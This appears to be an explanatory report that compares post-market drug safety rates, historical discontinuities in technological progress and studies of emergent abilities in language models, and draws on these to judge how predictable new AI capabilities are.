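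Downing and colleagues also found that drugs for psychiatric illness had 3.8 times as many events as other drugs, after adjusting for other differences. Drugs given accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on less complete evidence, had 2.2 times as many, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline had 1.9 times as many. Haste may not explain these differences, because drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Perhaps the reviewers could finish quickly because those drugs raised few doubts.

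In a later group of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69 per cent) had a later safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. This count makes the drugs look worse by comparison because it includes new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues left out. Six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

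New harms continue to appear for years after release. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20 per cent chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction.

### Why trials miss harms

Clinical trials before approval involve few people compared with the number who will eventually take the drug. If a harm strikes each patient with probability *r*, the chance that a trial of *n* patients includes at least one case is

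1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and a trial gives it to 3,000 people, the chance of seeing even one case is 26 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the trial would need about 3/*r* patients, where *r* is the rate of harm, which is 30,000 here. Once a million people take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them.

A single case is enough to reveal a drug's harm only if the harm is so unusual that a doctor would suspect the drug. Suppose a drug raises patients' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. No single heart attack would look suspicious. A year-long trial would need about 43,000 patients on the drug and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Yet if a million patients took the drug, it would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

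A one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to develop, however many people take part. Trials also tend to exclude certain groups, such as pregnant women and people taking several other medicines, so a harm confined to one of these groups will not appear until doctors prescribe the drug to them.

### Warnings that proved false

Regulators who act on early signs of harm will sometimes act against a harm that does not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, tried to find out how often this happens. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called overreactions to health or environmental risks, mostly from a handful of books and articles. They compared each case with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, and accepted only four as false alarms.

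They used a definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case qualifies if the authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. High confidence starts at 67 per cent on the scale they adopted.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For example, an American government programme found that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although some writers had dismissed the risk. In another third, including the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours, Hansen and Tickner judged the evidence unsettled. The rest fell into three smaller groups: cases where nobody had regulated the activity, cases where the critics had looked at only one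 of several dangers, and cases where a measure against one danger threatened to create another. Nitrites in cured meat belong to the last group, because they can form substances that cause cancer but also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning.

These rules make it hard for a case to count as a false alarm. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though large studies found no link with autism and vaccination rates fell in the United Kingdom. Excluding the scare is reasonable in a study of excessive regulation, but a study of how often warnings prove wrong would have to include it.

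False alarms are also hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A false alarm about cancer may therefore remain in the unsettled third for decades. If we leave out the unsettled cases and count only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, the share of false alarms rises from 4.5 to about 12 per cent.

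Hansen and Tickner's treatment of nuclear power is also debatable. Critics had argued that the risk to people living near reactors did not justify the long halt in building new ones in the United States. Hansen and Tickner reply that accidents can be serious, that radioactive waste is also dangerous, and that orders had fallen before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, mainly for economic reasons. These are good reasons to doubt that fear of radiation stopped construction, but neither high costs nor the danger from waste is evidence about whether the fear of living near a reactor was justified.

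Even the corrected share is hard to use, because the 88 cases were chosen by writers who thought regulation excessive. The list probably contains more false alarms than a random sample of warnings would, though it also omits false alarms that nobody complained about. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are real dangers that nobody acted on in time. To establish that, researchers would have to start from a complete list of warnings and follow each one, as Downing and colleagues did with drugs.

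One of the four accepted cases also raises the question of whether a false alarm counts as a mistake. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, and no epidemic occurred.

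The two previous pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of such a loss, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above 2 to 3.5 per cent. The real threshold was higher, because no vaccine prevents everything and the programme itself led to some deaths. Even so, officials could reasonably have gone ahead while thinking a pandemic unlikely.

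One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine after a clearer sign appeared would take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks began.

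### The rates side by side

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses far from the original use | 430 new uses | 42% of new uses | Andriani and colleagues |
| Drugs with at least one such use, mostly after 13 to 15 years | 83 drugs | 45% of drugs | Andriani and colleagues |
| Furniture modifications that added a new function | More than 3,000 modifications on a website | Nearly half of modifications | *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* |
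| Drugs with a safety event within ten years | 222 drugs | 31% of drugs | Downing and colleagues |
| New boxed warnings | 562 antibody-years | 3.4% a year | *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* |
| New boxed warnings with no milder warning before | 562 antibody-years | 0.9% a year | *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* |
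| Drugs withdrawn from the market | 528 drugs | 4.2% of drugs | *How safe are new drugs?* |
| Confirmed false alarms | 88 alleged false alarms | 4.5% of allegations | Hansen and Tickner |

The two figures near 45 per cent in the first rows have different denominators and are close only by coincidence. The last row is the only one whose denominator is a number of accusations.

### From drugs to AI models

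Andriani and colleagues expect other industries to broadly resemble pharmaceuticals, with many new functions arising through exaptation and users discovering most of them, though they call this speculative. AI models share the features that matter most for their argument. Developers test a model on a limited set of tasks, then release it to a much larger and more varied group of people, who try things no tester tried. These users are very likely to find something new, which is one reason to monitor models after release.

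The 42 per cent figure has no counterpart for AI models. A general-purpose language model doesn't have a short list of approved uses, as a drug does, so nobody can say what share of its later uses are far from the original ones. A rate like that of Downing and colleagues would be easier to construct. It could be the share of released models for which the developer later had to add a safeguard or withdraw access because of something it learned after release.

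Even then, drugs would be an imperfect guide to AI, because a drug does not change. When doctors discover a new effect, such as aspirin's action on platelets, the drug had it from the start, so the rates for drugs measure how long existing properties go undiscovered. A new version of an AI model may have abilities that the previous version lacked, in addition to any that people have yet to discover in the old one. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a new drug from the same chemical family, which has to go through its own trials.

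The delays seen with drugs do not carry over to AI models either. The median time to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, which is longer than many AI models stay in use, but a model can also build up use much faster than a drug. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000 and has a million conversations a day, about 100 dangerous conversations take place on the first day. A drug might take years to reach a million patients. People can still fail to recognise harm that is spread thinly over many users, as doctors who did not compare cases did with thalidomide. Once one user has found out how to bring out an ability, others can copy the method at once, whereas a doctor who finds a new use for a drug still has to show that it works in other patients.

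Rare behaviour is easier to test for in AI models than in drugs. Few companies could recruit 30,000 patients to look for a rare side effect, but a developer can run a model 30,000 times at modest cost. These runs help testers find rare behaviour as long as they know what to look for and their test cases resemble real use.

The rate of about 30 per cent in ten years should therefore not serve as a forecast for AI models, and it is unclear whether it would be too high or too low. The antibody figures may be more useful to a developer deciding how much notice to expect, because most serious warnings came several years after milder ones. But each drug was a fixed molecule, about which evidence accumulated patient by patient, so drugs offer no evidence on how much notice there is when the product itself is changing.

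## How often does progress jump far ahead of its trend?

Ships, telegraphs and AI models, unlike drugs, improve from one version to the next, so we can ask how often a new version far exceeded the earlier trend. The largest attempt to count such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in 2020.

### Measuring a jump in years

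The researchers first choose a metric, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect its record values over time. At each new record they decide what the trend had been until then, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and work out the average rate of progress along it. They then calculate

discontinuity = (progress since the last record / earlier rate of progress) − years since the last record.

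AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the hypothetical example of a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development then raises it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the time elapsed, a field that stands still for a century and then jumps back to its trend has no discontinuity.

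A discontinuity is "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred. It is also "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. A record far above a line drawn through sparse or erratic data does not qualify as robust, because such a line is not very reliable.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable is one of the largest jumps in the collection. Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship, which took about nine days at the record speed of 14 knots. The new cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the speed of a 140-character message and puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend.

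A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. A message of 140 characters is about a quarter as long as the Queen's, so it would have taken some four hours to send, equivalent to a ship crossing at 750 knots. If record speeds at sea had been rising from 14 knots by a third of a knot a year, ships would have needed about 2,200 years to reach 750 knots. A third of a knot is 2.4 per cent of 14 knots, and if speeds had instead grown by that percentage every year, ships would have needed only about 170 years. The jump is large either way, but it is about thirteen times as many years under linear growth as under exponential growth.

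The choice of metric matters as much. A ship carries a long letter as fast as a short one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calculates that the ship was faster than the cable for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Engineers also measure communications systems by the amount of information they can carry multiplied by the distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of ten years or more in that product between 1840 and 2015. The group has since noted uncorrected errors on that page, though it thinks the conclusion still holds.

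### What the count found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Grace's summary mentions 37 trends at the start and 38 later on.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (ten years or more) | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| Large (a hundred years or more) | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| Substantial and robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
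| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

One event can cause jumps in several trends. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 large and robust ones came from only ten. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

On average, large, robust jumps made up only 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend but accounted for 14 per cent of its total progress.

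Discontinuities also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in rate at some point, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. One example is superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It jumped in 1987 and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

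### The ship that was 400 years early, or 11

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's SS *Great Eastern*, which AI Impacts dates to 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts lacked long-run data for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This seems a fair substitute, because three years earlier the world's largest ship was only about 4 per cent bigger than the Navy's largest warship. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of the trend.

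But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Their sizes fit a hyperbola, a curve of the form

size = *C* / (*T* − *t*),

where *t* is the date, *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity, here the late 1860s. On such a curve, size doubles every time the remaining years halve. If *T* is 14 years away, a ship five times the current size is due when a fifth of those years remain, in about 11 years. No ship, however enormous, could be more than 14 years early. AI Impacts gets 11 or 13 years for the *Great Eastern* on this basis, depending on how one measures size. The warship trends themselves have eleven discontinuities in tonnage and six in displacement under the usual method, and none of ten years or more under the hyperbola.

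The hyperbola fits the past better, but it predicted later ship sizes poorly. It implied that ships would become infinitely large, when by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build one bigger than the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts does not normally search for better-fitting curves, which is sensible, because with enough freedom to choose the curve one can make almost any jump disappear. Still, the *Great Eastern*'s place among the ten large, robust events depends on that policy.

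### From a count to a rate

The 32 per cent of trends with a large, robust jump is not a base rate for technology. The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, some from readers who had been offered a reward and some from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then favoured the suggestions most likely to contain a jump and those with good data. Smooth trends were therefore less likely to be included, so AI Impacts calls its figures a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

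The rate of large, robust jumps, averaged across the trends, was about 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, a single trend has about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in a decade, and someone following 38 trends would expect to see one every 26 years. Pooling all the years in the collection gives a rate of only about 0.02 per cent a year, because a few series go back thousands of years and have poor early data.

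To avoid choosing technologies for their jumps, Nuño Sempere took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology for *Added techprior database* (2020). They ranged from aviation to candle making and roller coasters. Relying mostly on the Wikipedia articles, he judged whether each technology had ever had a discontinuity, and answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big (24 per cent of the technologies). Assuming a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that about 8 per cent of technologies have a large, robust jump at some time.

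A member of the AI Impacts team replied that some of the categories are very broad. Robotics, for instance, contains many separate technologies, so it will probably have had a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere then divided his list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrow ones. Big discontinuities were equally common in both, at 24 per cent (5 broad categories and 7 narrow ones). Medium discontinuities were more common in the broad categories, at 29 per cent (6 categories) against 10 per cent (3 categories). The numbers are too small to settle whether breadth matters, but there is no sign that it inflated the 24 per cent figure for big discontinuities.

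Sempere's reliance on his own judgement may be a bigger problem. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his 50 technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Sempere rated seven of the eight as having big discontinuities. In aviation, he counted the Wright brothers' first flights as a big discontinuity, but AI Impacts found only one in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to measure a discontinuity, and the first aeroplane had no earlier airspeed records to compare with.

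Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Leaving out printing, the first big discontinuity came on average 88 years after either 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. From this he estimated a chance of about 1 per cent a year for technologies that have a big discontinuity at some point. For a technology we know nothing about, the calculation also has to include the years of technologies that never had one. If the other 38 had existed for 150 years each, there would be 11 big discontinuities in roughly 6,700 technology-years, or 0.16 per cent a year. Cutting that to a third, to count only the large, robust discontinuities, gives about 0.05 per cent, which is between AI Impacts' two figures. The agreement is encouraging, but both projects relied heavily on judgement and partly covered the same history.

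### Which trends jumped, and did anyone intend it?

| Event | What jumped | What the makers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | A monumental tomb |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | A passenger ship for the Far East |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Fast messages |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A cable that lasted |
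| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | To shell Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | To cross without landing and win a prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | A road from New York to New Jersey |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | A far more powerful bomb |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | To reach another continent |
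| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | Superconductors that work at higher temperatures |

All ten were deliberate projects, and none is an unplanned capability. In a few cases, though, the measured quantity was a by-product. The Paris Gun's shells rose about 25 miles, when the previous record was around one mile, because a shell has to go very high to travel 75 miles. The German army wanted that range, and it wanted to damage Parisian morale.

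Aeroplanes and missiles each jumped ahead of the trend in transatlantic speed when they became able to cross the ocean. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until 1909, but it could not fly far. Speed and range both improved gradually, and by 1919, when an aeroplane could first make the crossing, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to make the crossing by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump by following the speed of rockets, but not from the record for crossing the ocean.

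Researchers were looking for the superconductor but had good reason not to expect it. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that limit, and the following year a related material passed 90 degrees.

The collection could hardly have included an unplanned capability, because a function nobody has thought of has no earlier records, and so no trend to compare it with. The rate of jumps is therefore not a usable estimate of the rate of unplanned capabilities.

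Jumps were concentrated in single features of products, such as ship size or building height. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product does its job had no large ones. Builders can improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others, as the Paris Gun's designers sacrificed accuracy and shell weight. Overall performance is harder to improve this way, and value for money is harder still. AI Impacts found no jumps in value for money, but it could easily have missed some because it had only three measures, all with poor data. The only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had no substantial discontinuities.

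Famous inventions did not always cause sudden jumps either. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, because an effective but unpleasant treatment already existed and deaths had begun their steepest fall slightly before penicillin was widely available.

### Progress as a random walk

AI Impacts looked for exceptional events. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked instead how far ordinary progress strays from its trend. They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Their model is a random walk with drift,

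*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is a random shock from a normal distribution with standard deviation *K*. Without the shocks, the cost would fall exponentially. With them, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a lucky or unlucky year shifts the whole future path. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, the effect of one good year would be gone by the next.

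To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extend the average change over the past *m* years. The variance of the forecast's error is then

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The second comes from estimating the trend from only *m* years of data, and it becomes the larger term when the forecast extends more than *m* years ahead. For solar panels, whose cost had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 33. The formula gives a ten-year forecast of their cost a 95 per cent range from about a third of the central estimate to three times it.

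The researchers tested the model on historical data. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes, and compared them with what happened. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Allowing for this widens the forecast range for solar panels to a factor of about four in each direction.

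Forecasting with Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units made so far instead of to time, would not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when a forecast from the time trend is badly wrong, one from Wright's law is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

In this model a jump is a very large shock that permanently moves the cost to a new level, after which progress continues at the old rate. Grace, however, found that jumps often come with a change of rate. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. They do not model the breaks separately, but their measured errors include the effect.

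The model also shows that "years of progress" is an awkward unit. A ten-year jump in the cost of solar panels would be a shock of nearly seven standard deviations, which should practically never happen under a normal distribution. Primary aluminium got cheaper by only about 2 per cent a year, with *K* = 0.08, so a ten-year jump is 2.5 standard deviations and should occur about once in 160 years through ordinary fluctuation. Rates of progress differ even more widely across all technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 fields, which range from 1.9 to 228.8 per cent a year. Ten years of progress is a gain of about a fifth in the slowest field and more than 100,000-fold in the fastest. Using past jumps to set a safety margin therefore requires converting them from years into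 the units of the ability being tested.

Under the random-walk model, a hundred-year jump is almost impossible for any of the 53 technologies, yet AI Impacts found 14 such jumps that it considered robust. Both results can be right, because Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of goods already on sale, while most of AI Impacts' jumps were in the records of single, exceptional objects. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of extreme shocks, but their series are short and total only about 1,000 technology-years. If large jumps occurred at AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a sample of that size would still have a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

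## How many abilities of language models appear abruptly as the models grow?

AI Impacts had only two AI trends in its collection. Language models offer many more, because researchers can give hundreds of tests to models of different sizes. They can count how many scores rise steadily with size and how many stay flat up to some size and then rise sharply.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

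Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when the model is certain and right and grows as *p* falls. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls very regularly as models grow. Researchers describe this with a scaling law, a fitted formula such as

*L*(*N*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*N*<sub>0</sub>/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>,

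where *N* is the number of weights, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *N*<sub>0</sub> and *α* are constants.

A language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls predictably as the model grows, but single skills are harder to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 per cent, small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30 per cent and the full model, with 280 billion weights, scored 60 per cent. The paper compares the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather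 on one day. Each task contributes so little to the loss that a model can learn to add without visibly changing it.

Some of the abruptness may come from gaps between the models' sizes. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, and Gopher had none between 7.1 and 280 billion. Even a steady rise would look like a jump if nobody had built the models in between. Each point on these graphs also represents a single model, and models of the same size can perform differently depending on the seed, the random starting point of their training.

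### Counting emergent abilities

The best-known count is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues. They call an ability emergent if scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size and then rise well above it. The examples they collected from earlier research appear at very different sizes. Writing out the working helped a model with only 40 million weights add eight-digit numbers, but no model scored well above random guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences until PaLM, with 540 billion weights.

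For a complete list of tasks, Wei and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of 210 that hundreds of researchers had contributed. They sorted all the tasks by hand.

| How scores changed with size | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Emerged with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emerged only with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Stayed at the level of guessing | 45 | 21% |
| Anything else | 40 | 19% |

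So 67 of the 210 tasks, or 32 per cent, were emergent. The last row includes tasks on which scores were unrelated to model size, tasks on which larger models did worse, and tasks with too few questions to judge.

As with drugs, the rate depends on the denominator and on when the count stops. The emergent share rises to 54 per cent if we include only the 125 tasks on which larger models clearly did better, smoothly or otherwise. If Wei and colleagues had counted before PaLM existed, they would have found only 25 emergent tasks, or 12 per cent. Scores on another 87 would have looked flat, but PaLM then did better than guessing on 42 of those. The 45 tasks that were still flat in 2022 could therefore still emerge in later models, and a flat score was poor evidence that a model of the same kind would never succeed.

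When GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test, its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test without any such change.

Size was only part of the cause, though. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights was enough for 14 of the 42 tasks that emerged with that model. This version was smaller than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models and took less computation to train, so better data or a better design probably made the difference. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion weights or more, but other researchers soon made it work with 11 billion. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the methods used to build models at the time.

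The classification also required judgement about what counts as "near-random". Two of the researchers worked through the tasks together and agreed on every one they labelled emergent, but because they worked together, this is weak evidence that independent judges would have agreed. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic, but a relatively low share of the tasks tagged as arithmetic or mathematics were emergent.

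### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. Here are four imaginary models, each larger than the one before:

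| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss roughly halves at each step, as it might under a scaling law, and so does the number of wrong tokens. But the score for complete answers rises from almost nothing to 60 per cent. Small tests make this rise look more abrupt. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model has a 55 per cent chance of getting none right and so appearing completely unable to do the task.

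Multiple-choice tests also hide gradual progress. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. If the probability it gives the right option rises from 24 to 26 per cent, its score can go from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability seemed to appear suddenly when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but the same answers showed steady improvement when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each one. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance.

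They then looked at BIG-Bench as a whole, using a measure of abruptness that its creators had proposed:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step between neighbouring model sizes.

The emergence score is negative if the model with the lowest result is larger than the model with the highest. Five models scoring 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 would have an emergence score of 4, while five scoring 1, 2, 1, 2 and 80 would have one of 79. High emergence scores appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under two metrics, the multiple-choice mark and the exact match of a whole answer.

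How much that concentration proves depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If 90 per cent of the tasks used them, we would expect them to account for about 90 per cent of the emergent abilities even if the choice of metric had no effect. Rescoring the same model on the same task gives more direct evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice marks had jumped. When they replaced the marks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

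"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of measurement can create an apparent jump. The researchers trained a series of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the networks seemed to acquire the ability quite suddenly.

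Some of the reported cases may also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models. That gives about 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million), and a few would probably look abrupt by luck.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts of measurement, but that language models may still have others that are truly emergent. Its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, made a stronger claim to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments better support the paper's more cautious conclusion, because they cover only a few families of models and many of the most capable models were closed to outside researchers.

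### Abilities that stay flat under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric. They measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks, and found that the loss fell with model size even among the small models whose scores were no better than guessing. So the two groups largely agree that small models can improve without any change in their scores. Wei and colleagues still called the tasks emergent, because they could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

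They also tried metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. Three tasks still showed a jump. The metrics may have produced these jumps, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that both can turn a small change in error into a large change in score. BLEU, for instance, multiplies together scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer can share every word with the reference answer and still score zero if no four-word sequence matches.

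Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a stronger case that some abilities appear abruptly. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell, but on the other four they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

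Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with smooth metrics on two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and a Chinese exam called C-Eval. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve before then, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent, without reading the question, has a Brier score of

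(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that is confidently wrong scores much worse than 0.75. A small model can therefore improve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. None of the models scored better than 0.75 until the loss reached 2.2.

Part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could reflect lower confidence rather than better knowledge, which casts some doubt on the rescoring. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities in three multiple-choice tasks. The loss fell for both right and wrong answers, and the two losses separated only at a certain size, where the scores also rose. Lower confidence would not explain the results for arithmetic, where the smaller models were getting more of the digits right.

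Du and colleagues found a threshold on four of 12 benchmarks, but those four cover only two kinds of task. Two are broad exams, and the other two are a set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually, which is less alarming than a leap from nothing to mastery. A developer could track the ability once it had appeared, but could not tell from the flat scores beforehand when it would appear.

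If *η* is the loss at which an ability appears, the scaling law gives the size of model needed to reach it:

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> × (*η* − *L*<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/*α*</sup>.

The exponent makes this size very sensitive to *η*. If *α* is 0.3, an ability whose threshold is half as far above *L*<sub>∞</sub> needs a model ten times as large. The formula holds only for a fixed amount of training data. More data also lowers the loss, which helps explain how LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on MMLU. The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other developers' models, because the loss also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

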